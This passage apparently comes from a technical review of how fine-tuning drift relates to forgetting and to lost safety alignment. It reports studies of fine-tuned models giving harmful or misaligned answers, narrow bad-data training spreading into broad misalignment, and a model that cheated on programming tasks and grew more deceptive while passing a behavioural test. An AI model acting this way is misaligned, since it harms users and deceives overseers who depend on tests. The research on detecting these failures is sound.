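These figures all come from the toy network. For the language models, the fit on forward KL had an $R^2$ of 0.71, and there are no published figures for the other measures. At that $R^2$, the typical prediction error is more than half of the overall spread in forgetting, compared with a fifth at the toy network's 0.96.

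Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the weaker fit to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy, which is plausible. If the true relation were as tight as in the toy network, random error would need to make up only about 14% of the variation in each of the two measurements to lower $R^2$ to 0.71. They also point out that the errors around the fitted curve average zero, but this is no evidence for their explanation, because the errors of a least-squares curve always average zero.

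A more serious worry is that the fit pools different training methods. Suppose forgetting is 4 points higher on average in SFT runs than in reinforcement-learning runs, and varies within each method with a standard deviation of 1 point, unrelated to KL. If KL had one high value for every SFT run and one low value for every reinforcement-learning run, the fit would still reach an $R^2$ of 0.8. In the toy network, this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the two SFT datasets led to different trade-offs between old and new tasks but followed the same curve of forgetting against KL. For the language models, the paper gives no fit for the SFT runs alone, which a team comparing its own SFT runs would want.

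The table also omits the most obvious alternative, KL on the old task, which would have been easy to compute because clothing images were the only old task. The closest measure in the table is the Fisher-weighted distance, whose matrix was computed with inputs from the old task. This distance approximates old-task KL when the update is small and the matrix is complete, so its modest value of 0.58 suggests that at least one of those conditions failed.

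Activation measures predicted forgetting poorly in the toy network, but in a language model they clearly separated reinforcement learning from SFT. At similar accuracy on the new task, the reinforcement-learning models had a similarity of 0.94 to the starting checkpoint and the SFT models 0.56, measured with a version of CKA that uses only each text's nearest neighbours. A measure can evidently distinguish two training methods without predicting how much a model will forget in a particular run.

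### Does drift only reflect how much a model has learned?

Drift and forgetting both tend to grow as training goes on, so they could be correlated simply because some models have trained further than others. Experiments from 2024 show how closely drift can follow learning. Kalajdzievski fine-tuned Llama 2 7B chat with LoRA at six ranks, for 260 steps, on either OpenOrca or 100 recent news articles, and fitted a straight line:

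$$\text{forgetting} = s - c \times \text{fine-tuning loss}$$

The slope $c$ was 1.73 for OpenOrca and 1.06 for the news. For each 0.1 drop in fine-tuning loss, forgetting rose by about 0.17 nats for OpenOrca and 0.11 nats for the news. Across all six ranks, $R^2$ was 0.945 for OpenOrca and 0.974 for the news.

"Forgetting" in this equation is the cross-entropy measure described earlier, so the law relates drift, not lost capabilities, to progress on the new task. When Kalajdzievski tested one of the models on ARC, the science questions, training on the news had lowered its accuracy substantially, while training on OpenOrca had lowered it much less, although drift had risen in both cases. The $R^2$ values are also high partly because the data are successive checkpoints from a few runs, and two quantities that both change steadily over time will usually lie close to a line when plotted against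 each other.

Two models can learn equally well during fine-tuning and forget different amounts, which makes it possible to test whether drift matters separately from learning. Rofin and colleagues found that, at the same SFT loss, a higher learning rate led to more forgetting. Kalajdzievski had earlier concluded that neither early stopping nor a different number of trainable weights can avoid forgetting at a given level of fine-tuning performance. This is too strong as a general rule, since the line relating forgetting to fine-tuning performance tended to underestimate forgetting for other fine-tuning methods and very different numbers of trained weights.

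### Choosing labels that keep drift low

Shenfeld and colleagues ran such a test on the toy task. They looked for the labels that would make the network always correct while moving it as little as possible from its starting distribution, and called them oracle labels.

Suppose the starting network, shown a 4, gives 18% probability to each of the five even labels and 2% to each odd one. To always be correct, it must move the 10% on odd labels to even ones. The always-correct distribution closest to the starting one keeps the even labels in their old proportions, at 20% each. The other two SFT datasets also train the network to always be correct, but they move it much further from its starting point.

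| Labels for an even digit | Accuracy if the network learns them perfectly | Reverse KL from the start (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle: each even label 20% of the time | 100% | 0.105 |
| 0 or 4, half the time each | 100% | 1.022 |
| Always 0 | 100% | 1.715 |

The paper mistakenly defines the oracle by forward KL, which is infinite for any distribution that gives no probability to a label the starting network sometimes chose. Using reverse KL, as the paper's proof does, or leaving out the wrong labels fixes this, and both give the same oracle.

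SFT on the oracle labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning and gave the best compromise of any method in the study. Only the labels differed from the other SFT runs; the network, images and loss were the same. If SFT itself, or learning to tell odd from even, had caused the forgetting, the new labels should not have helped. Another test applied SFT to labels produced by a network already trained with reinforcement learning. The student matched its teacher on both old and new tasks, within noise, so the distribution a model learns seems to matter more than the algorithm used to train it.

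This is much better evidence of a causal link than a correlation would be, but it doesn't isolate KL. Labels that are closer to the network's own predictions probably also change its weights and activations less. Training on the oracle labels was also nearly the same task as the network's first training, which used labels drawn at random from all those of the right parity. Nobody can build such an oracle for essays or computer programs, because that would require knowing the probability of every correct response.

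Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a mechanism by examining single training steps. Steps that caused a larger KL change on ParityMNIST tended to point more towards weights that raise the loss on clothing images, but the researchers can't explain why.

### Why on-policy training stays closer

In SFT, the correct responses come from a fixed dataset. In on-policy training, they come from the model itself, and a short calculation shows why this limits drift. For one prompt, let $p$ be the model's distribution over responses, $S$ the set of correct responses and $p(S)$ their total probability. Sampling responses and throwing away the wrong ones gives the distribution $p(y)/p(S)$ over the correct ones, written $p(\cdot \mid S)$. For any distribution $q$ that is always correct,

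$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid S)\big) - \log p(S)$$

The last term doesn't depend on $q$, and the first is zero only when $q$ is the filtered distribution. So among models that always answer correctly, the one with the lowest reverse KL keeps the starting model's correct answers in their original proportions. Its reverse KL is $-\log p(S)$, which is 0.92 nats per response if the starting model was right 40% of the time, and 4.6 nats if it was right 1% of the time. Some drift is therefore unavoidable, and more is required for a task the starting model could hardly do.

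With rewards of 0 and 1, a step of basic policy-gradient training raises the probability of the model's own correct samples, which moves the model slightly towards the filtered distribution. The model then samples again from its new distribution. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, repeating this leads to the always-correct model closest to the starting one in reverse KL. One condition is that the models form an exponential family, a mathematically convenient class. Neural networks don't in general belong to this class, so the theorem explains a tendency but doesn't guarantee it for a real model.

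Unlike SFT, reinforcement learning samples responses from the current model and lowers the probability of wrong answers as well as raising that of right ones. To find out which difference mattered, the researchers trained the 3-billion-parameter model on chemistry with two further methods. The first, 1–0 Reinforce, samples responses from the current model and applies the SFT loss only to the correct ones, so it is on-policy but never learns from wrong answers. The second, SimPO, learns from right and wrong answers that other models wrote. 1–0 Reinforce behaved much like GRPO, and SimPO much like SFT. Sampling from the current model apparently kept drift and forgetting low, though the comparison covers only one task.

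Training on text in a model's own words does not always prevent it from losing capabilities. Padmanabhan and colleagues tried having the starting checkpoint rewrite each training document, then fine-tuning it on the rewrites. Llama 3.1 8B lost 20 points on IFEval after training on rewritten KUP news, compared with 17 after training on the originals. After training on BioASQ's biomedical documents, it lost 10 points with the rewrites and none with the originals. The rewrites contained facts that the model would hardly have written without seeing the document, so they were presumably still improbable when the document was absent. The model also wrote the rewrites only once, before training, whereas on-policy methods keep sampling as the model changes.

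### A mathematical model of dropped behaviour

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, analyse a deliberately simple model that can produce two kinds of output, old and new. It gives the old kind a total probability of $\beta$ and the new kind $1-\beta$, and it already has the details of both exactly right. The developers then apply SFT using only new examples. If the two kinds don't overlap, the loss is

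$$-\log(1-\beta)$$

The loss is 0.69 at $\beta = 0.5$ and 0.11 at $\beta = 0.1$, and it reaches its minimum only at $\beta = 0$. The old behaviour disappears even though nothing in the data contradicts it, because any probability assigned to it reduces the probability left for the new examples. If a share $\lambda$ of the training examples shows the old behaviour, the minimum moves to $\beta = \lambda$.

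The loss of old behaviour slows over time. When training adjusts the log-odds of $\beta$, the share of old behaviour, and there is no overlap, $\beta$ changes at a rate of $-\beta^2(1-\beta)$. It therefore takes about twice as long to fall from 5% to 2.5% as from 10% to 5%. This may partly explain why short SFT runs often leave much of a model's old behaviour in place.

In the paper, "forward KL" means the SFT objective, not drift from the starting checkpoint, but its setting is also useful for studying drift. If $\beta$ falls from 0.5 to 0.01, the forward KL between the starting and fine-tuned models is 1.61 nats and the reverse KL is 0.64. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the forward KL grows without limit, while the reverse KL levels off at 0.69. A measure that keeps rising as the last of the old behaviour disappears might well predict forgetting a little better, as forward KL did in the toy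 network.

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan also show that reinforcement learning can preserve the old behaviour when the target is a mixture that includes that behaviour. If the old part of the model is already right, the pressure to change it is proportional to the overlap between old and new outputs. For Gaussian outputs with centres $\delta$ standard deviations apart, the bound on that overlap shrinks as $e^{-\delta^2/8}$, which is 0.14 at $\delta = 4$ and 0.0003 at $\delta = 8$.

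This comparison assumes that the reinforcement learning target contains the old behaviour and the SFT data don't, which favours reinforcement learning. The analysis also leaves out prompts, so all outputs share a single probability distribution. In a real language model, making a chemistry answer more likely doesn't directly make the answer to a history question less likely. The theory therefore fits best when the old and new behaviours are alternative responses to similar prompts, for example when SFT replaces one style of answering with another. Forgetting on unrelated prompts has to come from the shared weights, which the theory does not model.

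### Where the prediction failed

Padmanabhan and colleagues found mixed correlations between forgetting and KL on the training text. They compared the starting checkpoint with versions fine-tuned by different methods, including ordinary fine-tuning, LoRA and a KL penalty.

| Model | Training documents | Correlation with loss on IFEval | Correlation with loss on MATH-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | KUP | +0.22 | +0.54 |
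| Llama 3.1 8B | BioASQ | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | KUP | +0.51 | +0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | BioASQ | −0.55 | −0.40 |

Each correlation uses six points. The usual test of whether a correlation $r$ from $n$ points differs from zero computes

$$t = r\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-r^2}}$$

With six points, $t$ has to exceed 2.78 in size for significance at the 5% level, and solving for $r$ gives

$$|r| > \frac{2.78}{\sqrt{2.78^2 + 4}} \approx 0.81$$

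None of the eight correlations is close to statistically significant. The 95% interval is roughly −0.48 to 0.94 for the correlation of +0.54, and −0.94 to 0.47 for the correlation of −0.55. The KUP results are therefore compatible with a strong relation or with none. The negative correlations on BioASQ don't show that drifting further protects a model from losing capabilities.

The BioASQ results make it doubtful that a relation as tight as the one Shenfeld and colleagues found holds for every dataset and benchmark. That relation's $R^2$ of 0.71 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.84, well above the top of the interval for −0.55. The evidence is weaker than three negative values might suggest, because the two correlations in each row share the same six KL readings.

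Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, found that a model's HellaSwag score fell as its KL from the starting checkpoint rose when they trained it with evolution strategies, but was unrelated to KL when they used GRPO. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. With evolution strategies, the model came close to its best Countdown score by about step 200 but kept losing accuracy on HellaSwag, ending about 10% below its best HellaSwag score. With GRPO, the HellaSwag score stayed stable.

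The lack of a correlation for GRPO means little by itself, because the model hardly forgot anything. Abdi and colleagues suggest that GRPO's small KL penalty kept drift from building up. But they also describe GRPO's performance as stable over a broader range of KL. If that range included values at which the evolution-strategy model had lost accuracy, the same KL would have accompanied forgetting under one method but not the other. They give no correlation coefficients, and the result comes from one model, one new task and one old benchmark.

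The experiments by Hoy and colleagues, described earlier, point to a similar problem. New-task KL after the first of their four tasks ranked the two methods in the wrong order for eventual loss on MMLU, while KL on the other three tasks ranked them correctly. The opposite was true for IFEval, so neither KL reliably predicted the loss of every ability. Rojas Nunez and colleagues likewise found that, after reinforcement learning on top of SFT, a model with the larger KL had kept more of its old abilities.

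### Reasons for the disagreement

Some of the conflict could come from how widely the runs in each study differ. If drift hardly varies between runs, other influences on forgetting will hide its effect. Suppose the correlation is $r$ over a wide range of KL, and a second study covers a range whose standard deviation is only a fraction $u$ as large. If the scatter around the line is the same, the second study should expect a correlation of

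$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

With $r = 0.84$, halving the spread lowers the correlation to 0.61, and quartering it lowers the correlation to 0.36. A narrow range can't turn a positive correlation negative, but with six points and a true correlation of 0.36, chance would produce a negative one about a quarter of the time.

Shenfeld and colleagues varied the learning rate ninefold in their language-model SFT runs, along with batch size and training length. Padmanabhan and colleagues used one learning rate for each model and dataset. For these two models, it was two to four times lower on BioASQ than on KUP. They don't publish the KL values, but their benchmark scores suggest that KL varied less on BioASQ than on KUP. Across ordinary fine-tuning and its four variants, Qwen2.5-7B lost 5 to 17 points on IFEval after KUP and 3 to 9 after BioASQ. IFEval has about 500 prompts, so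 a score near 80% has a standard error of nearly 2 points, which is large compared with the differences between the BioASQ runs.

The texts used to measure KL probably matter too. On documents full of new facts, a high KL may mostly reflect that the model has learned those facts, so KL on prior-task prompts measures change in old abilities more directly. In the toy network, the old and new tasks were both image classification with ten labels and shared nearly all their weights, so a large change on one could easily disturb the other. A large change on biomedical abstracts would presumably have less effect on how a model handles a user's request for exactly three bullet points.

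Drift is harder to compare across training methods because per-token KL reduces thousands of changed probabilities to one number, and two methods can reach the same number by changing different probabilities. LoRA and a KL penalty constrain a model in different ways, and an evolution strategy adds random movement that a gradient method doesn't. Pooling runs from several methods can therefore weaken a correlation between KL and lost capabilities that holds within each method, or create one that holds within none of them. Equal KL values are more likely to reflect similar changes when two runs differ only in learning rate or dataset size.

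These studies measured forgetting by benchmark scores, in which gains on some questions can hide losses on others. Harmon and colleagues instead count the questions that go from right to wrong. Drift after SFT may predict changed answers better than it predicts lost accuracy, as it did in the compressed models that Dutta and colleagues studied, but none of the studies above compared drift with counts of forgotten questions.

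Some benchmarks also leave little to forget. Harmon and colleagues estimate the share of questions to which a model really knew the answer, rather than guessing it, from its accuracy $\bar{a}$ and the number of options $k$:

$$F_{\max} = \frac{k\bar{a} - 1}{k - 1}$$

Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B scored 30.3% on GPQA, a set of difficult four-option science questions. By this formula, it knew only about 7% of the answers, so even complete forgetting would lower its score by only about 5 points, to the 25% expected from guessing. No drift measure could predict such small losses well, however much the model had changed.

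A team can check whether KL predicts forgetting in its own training by varying the learning rate, data and length of its SFT runs while keeping the method and starting checkpoint fixed. For an 80% chance of a significant result, it needs about nine independent runs if the true correlation is 0.84, or about 29 if it is 0.5. Checkpoints from the same run aren't independent, because most of the drift and forgetting in each was already present in the one before.

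## What drift says about lost alignment

A model can keep its scores in mathematics and general knowledge and still lose its alignment, the trained habits of refusing dangerous requests, answering honestly and not giving harmful advice. Most of these habits come from training after pretraining. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports how two small open models responded to 330 harmful instructions. The pretrained version of Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of them, and the chat version to none. For Gemma 7B, the figures were 85.4% and 2.1%. If fine-tuning moves a model back towards its pretrained version, as seems to happen in some runs, one would expect refusals to be among the first habits to weaken.

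Refusals also occur on very few prompts. People who use an assistant to summarise meetings may never send a request it should refuse, so comparison texts drawn from their use may contain no refusals.

Reasoning scores are a poor measure of lost alignment, because the data that damage reasoning most may not be the data that damage refusals most. In the experiments by Kalajdzievski described earlier, training on news articles lowered Llama's accuracy on science questions more than training on OpenOrca did, but OpenOrca weakened its refusals more, presumably because a model that learns to follow instructions better is also more likely to follow harmful ones. Neither fine-tuned model refused a request that the starting checkpoint had accepted, so every change was a lost refusal.

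### Refusals lost to ordinary data

The best-known evidence of this problem comes from *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), which fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B chat for one pass through datasets not designed to do harm. Alpaca and Dolly contain general instructions with helpful answers, and LLaVA-Instruct contains instructions about images. The test set had 30 harmful instructions in each of 11 categories that the developers' usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 graded every answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5.

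The 2024 paper used the same 330 instructions to test models fine-tuned on three narrower tasks: summarising chats (SAMSum), writing database queries (SQL Create Context) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). The table combines both sets of results. One model's starting rates differ between them, partly because the tests used different system prompts.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
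|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 7B chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 7B chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama 2 7B chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |
| Llama 2 7B chat | SAMSum | 1.5% | 23.4% |
| Llama 2 7B chat | SQL Create Context | 1.5% | 15.4% |
| Llama 2 7B chat | GSM8K | 1.5% | 3.3% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | SAMSum | 1.8% | 2.0% |
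| Gemma 1.1 7B | SQL Create Context | 1.8% | 2.8% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | GSM8K | 1.8% | 2.9% |

How much alignment a model loses depends heavily on both the model and the data. Llama lost the most from learning to summarise chats in the SAMSum dataset, a task with no obvious conflict with refusing, while Gemma hardly changed on the same data. In 2023 Qi and colleagues suggested ordinary forgetting and a tension between being helpful and being harmless as possible causes. The tension could explain the results for Alpaca and Dolly, but forgetting seems a better explanation for SAMSum. On Alpaca, lower learning rates and larger batches generally preserved more of Llama's refusals, as one would expect if drift were responsible. However, extra passes through the data did not reliably reduce refusals further, and the experiments did not measure drift.

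These are old models, and more recent results are milder. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four sets of harmless questions with good answers. They then asked it open-ended questions unrelated to the training and counted misaligned answers, which tests the model's general conduct rather than its refusals. The rate was 0.08% before fine-tuning. It rose to 1.34% after training on secure code and 0.33% after legal advice, but stayed at 0.12% or less after security and medical advice. The model trained on secure code also gave incoherent answers 11% of the time. Each figure comes from a single run. In the four 2026 comparisons by Elcock and colleagues, described earlier, alignment scores improved almost as often as they declined. Ordinary data can clearly weaken a model's alignment,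 but the size of the loss in one model is a poor guide to the loss in another.

### The first few tokens of an answer

A refusal usually states the decision in its first few words. In the 2024 tests, Llama 2 7B chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the harmful instructions, and the instruction-tuned Gemma opened with "I am unable" on 96.7%. Qi and colleagues then made the pretrained models, which had no refusal training, start their answers with such phrases. Llama's rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase, and Gemma's fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. Both pretrained models could evidently finish a refusal, even though they seldom began one. Alignment training could therefore prevent many harmful answers just by making the opening words of a refusal more likely.

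To check whether it had done so, they computed the KL divergence between each aligned model and its pretrained version at every token position in harmful answers that another model had written to the 330 instructions. For both Llama and Gemma, the KL was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones. The low later values measure how little the two versions differ when continuing an answer that the aligned model would almost never have begun. They don't measure the difference on the aligned model's own refusals, although the experiment with opening phrases suggests that the two versions would also differ little towards the end of those.

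Fine-tuning seems to affect the same positions. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama in ways that weakened its refusals, its KL from the starting checkpoint on harmful instructions rose most at the first few tokens. To test whether the early tokens mattered, they changed the SFT loss so as to restrain them:

$$-\sum_{t} \frac{2}{\beta_t}\log \sigma\left(\beta_t \log\frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_0(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

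Here $\pi_0$ is the starting checkpoint, $\pi$ the model in training, and $\beta_t$ sets how firmly the loss restrains position $t$. The gradient for each token is the usual SFT gradient multiplied by

$$w_t = \frac{2}{1 + r_t^{\beta_t}}, \qquad r_t = \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_0(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

At the start of training $r_t = 1$, so the weight is 1 and the method matches ordinary SFT. Once a token has become ten times as likely as it was at the start, its weight is 0.02 if $\beta_t = 2$ and 0.89 if $\beta_t = 0.1$. Qi and colleagues set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest, so after a moderate change training gave much less weight to the first five tokens and nearly full weight to the others.

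With this loss, Llama's rate of harmful answers was 3.2% instead of 23.4% after training on SAMSum, 3.2% instead of 15.4% after training on database queries, and 2.0% instead of 3.3% after training on mathematics. The loss lowered performance on the new task slightly for summaries (a score of 50.1 against 51.7) and queries (98.5 against 99.1), and more for mathematics (37.4% against 41.7%). All the training examples were harmless, so restraining the first words of their answers must have protected the model's response to harmful requests. That is good evidence that early tokens matter, at least in Llama. Gemma had lost so few refusals that the new loss had little to prevent.

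An average over the whole response is therefore a poor measure of drift on safety prompts. One of the Llama refusals quoted in the paper is 325 tokens long. If fine-tuning caused a KL of 1 nat at each of the first five tokens and 0.001 nats at each of the other 320, the mean over the whole response would be 0.016 nats per token, about half the KL that 4-bit storage caused in Llama 3 8B.

A five-token window is wrong for some newer models, which reason about a request before responding. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that assesses the user's intent and then produces a token that marks its decision. The KL between versions with and without the safety training was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and then faded. Both versions differed sharply from the original model at the first token, but only because the original begins its answer immediately, so measuring that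 token alone would have captured a change of format. In *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), another method that aligns a model through its reasoning, the KL from the original model stayed high throughout responses to safety prompts and was very low on general ones.

For a reasoning model, it makes sense to plot the KL by position first, then line the responses up at the decision or the start of the final answer. Which positions in a response the alignment training changes may also affect how well the alignment lasts. Qi and colleagues trained Llama further to return to a refusal after a harmful start, which raised its KL from the pretrained model at later positions. When they fine-tuned both models on ordinary data, the new model lost fewer refusals than the original.

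### How an average hides rare failures

Suppose a team measures the forward KL at the first response token on 10,000 prompts. On ten of them, the starting checkpoint was almost certain to begin a refusal, and fine-tuning has cut that probability to 0.25%, which gives a KL of 6 nats. The other 9,990 prompts have a KL of 0.002. The mean is

$$\frac{10 \times 6 + 9{,}990 \times 0.002}{10{,}000} \approx 0.008$$

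This is below the 0.01 at which models with random noise in their weights kept their accuracy. The 99th percentile is still 0.002 because the ten prompts are only 0.1% of the set, so the problem would show only in the very highest values.

A random 400 of these prompts would probably include none of the ten, and a sample with exactly one would have a mean of 0.017. A separate set of safety prompts solves the problem. If the 10,000 prompts contained twenty dangerous requests and fine-tuning changed the response to half of them, 300 similar requests would have a mean KL of about 3 nats, which is large enough to notice. The highest percentiles are still worth reporting for this set, as are results for each kind of request. In the 2023 experiments, Qi and colleagues found that benign fine-tuning weakened safety unevenly across the 11 categories, with malware, fraud, economic harm and political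 campaigning consistently among the weaker ones. But with only 30 prompts per category, a rate of 10% has a standard error of more than 5 points, so comparing categories requires more prompts in each.

Even on safety prompts, KL doesn't distinguish a lost refusal from a reworded one. If a model that used to begin with "I cannot" now begins with "I am unable", the KL at the first differing token may be several nats even though the model refuses as firmly as before. The only way to tell whether a refusal was lost is to sample complete answers from both models and judge them. Changes from refusal to compliance are best counted separately from changes in the other direction, for the same reason as with right and wrong answers on a benchmark.

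The same judge should grade the model's answers before and after fine-tuning. Kaczér and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and regraded some of the answers with GPT-4o. The ranking of the methods stayed the same, but the absolute scores could shift. Sample size also limits what a result with no harmful answers can show. If none of 330 answers is harmful, the true rate on such prompts could still be as high as 0.9%, at 95% confidence.

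KL remains useful alongside these tests because it can register a change that sampling would probably miss. If the chance of complying with a certain request rises from 0.1% to 2%, one sampled answer will still be a refusal 98% of the time. When the first token settles the matter, the reverse KL at that token is

$$0.98\ln\frac{0.98}{0.999} + 0.02\ln\frac{0.02}{0.001} \approx 0.041$$

which is about forty times the noise floor of 0.001 nats measured earlier for cached bfloat16 predictions.

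### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can also change how a model behaves on subjects its training data never mention. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code containing a security flaw. The model began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect the researchers called emergent misalignment.

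In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI and found it in other subjects. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and tested it on 44 prompts that might draw out bad conduct. Their grader counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Training on wrong answers in any of the eight fields led to broad misalignment. For example, the model trained on wrong answers about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to make money. Training on correct answers in the same fields did not lead to broad misalignment.

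The effect also appears in OLMo 3 7B, a recent open model. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that the model gave misaligned answers more than 40% of the time after training on wrong advice about cars, careers or education, compared with less than 5% before. The rate varied widely across the 44 test questions and was generally highest for those about safety and harm, so the overall rate depends strongly on which questions are asked.

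Some of that variation may be predictable. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's activations on the test questions before narrow fine-tuning could predict its alignment scores on those questions afterwards. It also found moderate to high overlap between the activation shifts on training prompts and those on test prompts. Drift on the training task may therefore give some information about drift elsewhere, but it doesn't identify which questions a model will misbehave on.

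### Keeping a harmful change narrow

In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 48-layer chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The model then gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. They also forced the change to stay narrow, to investigate why training so often produces a general change if a model can learn to give bad medical advice and nothing worse.

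Adding good advice on other subjects did not separate bad medical advice from general misalignment. The model still became broadly misaligned when bad medical advice was only a sixth of the data. General misalignment reached 0% only when the share fell to about a twelfth, and at that point the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

A KL penalty did keep the misalignment within medical advice. GPT-4o rewrote each medical example as a parallel one in another field, such as finance, with a correct and an incorrect answer. During training, the researchers penalised the KL divergence between the model and its starting checkpoint on these texts, while applying the usual SFT loss to the medical ones. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but no misaligned answers to the general questions. Results were similar with LoRA adapters of rank 1 and 32 and with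 a single vector added to the activations.

They then compared the narrow and general solutions by rescaling each to a range of sizes and recording the training loss. The general solution reached a lower loss, and it typically did so at a smaller norm. It was also more robust. The researchers replaced a trained matrix or vector $x$ with

$$x' = \sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}\,x + \varepsilon y$$

where $y$ is random noise at right angles to $x$. At every noise level $\varepsilon$, the loss rose more for the narrow solution. When they removed the KL penalty and went on training, the narrow model reverted to general misalignment.

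One reason suggested in the discussion below the post is that a narrow model has to classify each question as medical or not. If it assigns only a 95% probability to a question on jaw pain being medical, it has to split probability between bad and good advice, which raises the loss. A model that gives bad advice on everything doesn't need to make this distinction. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments did not test it directly.

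Weight distance can be misleading as a measure of lost alignment. By this measure, the narrow model often appears to have changed more, although only the general model was broadly misaligned. By contrast, KL from the starting checkpoint was about twice as high for the general model, on both medical and general questions. The difference on medical questions is more informative, because the penalty directly lowered the narrow model's KL on texts outside medicine.

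Testing behaviour alone can miss misalignment that a model has learned. Some models trained with a weaker KL penalty gave no misaligned answers until the researchers scaled up the trained addition. These models had learned the general change, but too weakly for it to affect their answers. With a stronger penalty, scaling up the addition did not produce misalignment.

The penalty's effect depends heavily on which texts it covers. Kaczér and colleagues applied such a penalty to the training examples while fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on deliberately bad answers in four fields. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers, from one run in each case.

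| Training data | General questions, no penalty | General questions, KL penalty | Training field, no penalty | Training field, KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0 | 0.4 | 51.6 | 25.7 |
| Bad legal advice | 25.3 | 2.2 | 22.7 | 8.7 |
| Bad medical advice | 19.8 | 1.6 | 51.7 | 35.8 |
| Bad security advice | 26.3 | 2.0 | 16.8 | 6.6 |

The penalty removed more than 90% of the general misalignment, but it also removed 31% to 62% of the change being taught. The penalty on other subjects left the medical change intact because it covered only texts where the researchers wanted no change. The two sets of figures are only roughly comparable because the models and tests differ.

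### Projecting the shift onto a trait

KL divergence and the length of an activation shift measure only the size of a change, so they can't distinguish a model that has become kinder from one that has become crueller by the same amount. Chen and colleagues addressed this in 2025 with persona vectors, directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits.

Kaczér and colleagues describe the construction for the trait "evil". The model answers a set of questions twice, once under a system prompt that tells it to be evil and once under a prompt that tells it to be helpful. Another model checks the answers, and only questions where both prompts had the intended effect remain. With $h_+(q_i)$ and $h_-(q_i)$ the average activations over the two answers to question $q_i$ at some layer, the vector is

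$$e = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_+(q_i) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_-(q_i)$$

Drift along a trait is the projection of the mean activation shift $\bar\delta$, from the starting checkpoint to the fine-tuned model, onto the trait direction $e$, which is $\bar\delta^\top e / \|e\|$. For example, if $e = (1, 0)$, two training runs might produce mean shifts of $(0.3, 0.4)$ and $(-0.3, 0.4)$. Both shifts have length 0.5, but their projections are 0.3 and −0.3, so the first model has moved towards the trait and the second away from it.

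Comparing two models by projecting onto a vector requires the vector to mean the same thing in both. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) provides some evidence that it does. Vectors taken from early pretraining checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B could still strengthen the same traits in the finished instruction-tuned model. A direction that still works after most of pretraining and all of post-training should also work after a short SFT run.

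The strongest evidence that such directions track misalignment comes from Wang and colleagues, who used a sparse autoencoder to split GPT-4o's activations into features. They looked for features that became more active after training on bad data. One of these, which they called the "toxic persona", was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Its change in activation separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones without error across all the subjects they examined. Adding the feature's direction to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such answers, so the connection is causal.

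Wang and colleagues also propose the feature as an early warning of misalignment. They trained models on mixtures of good and bad data and found mild misalignment when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The feature's activation had already risen substantially with 5% bad data, when models still scored 0% for misalignment on the main behavioural test. Each mixture was used to train a separate model, so the result doesn't show that the feature would rise before bad conduct appeared within a single training run. The models trained on 5% bad data also may not have had anything wrong with them. A model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks gives better evidence that the feature can reveal problems the main test misses. It also scored 0% on that test while its toxic persona feature was more active, and other tests found that it had become more deceptive.

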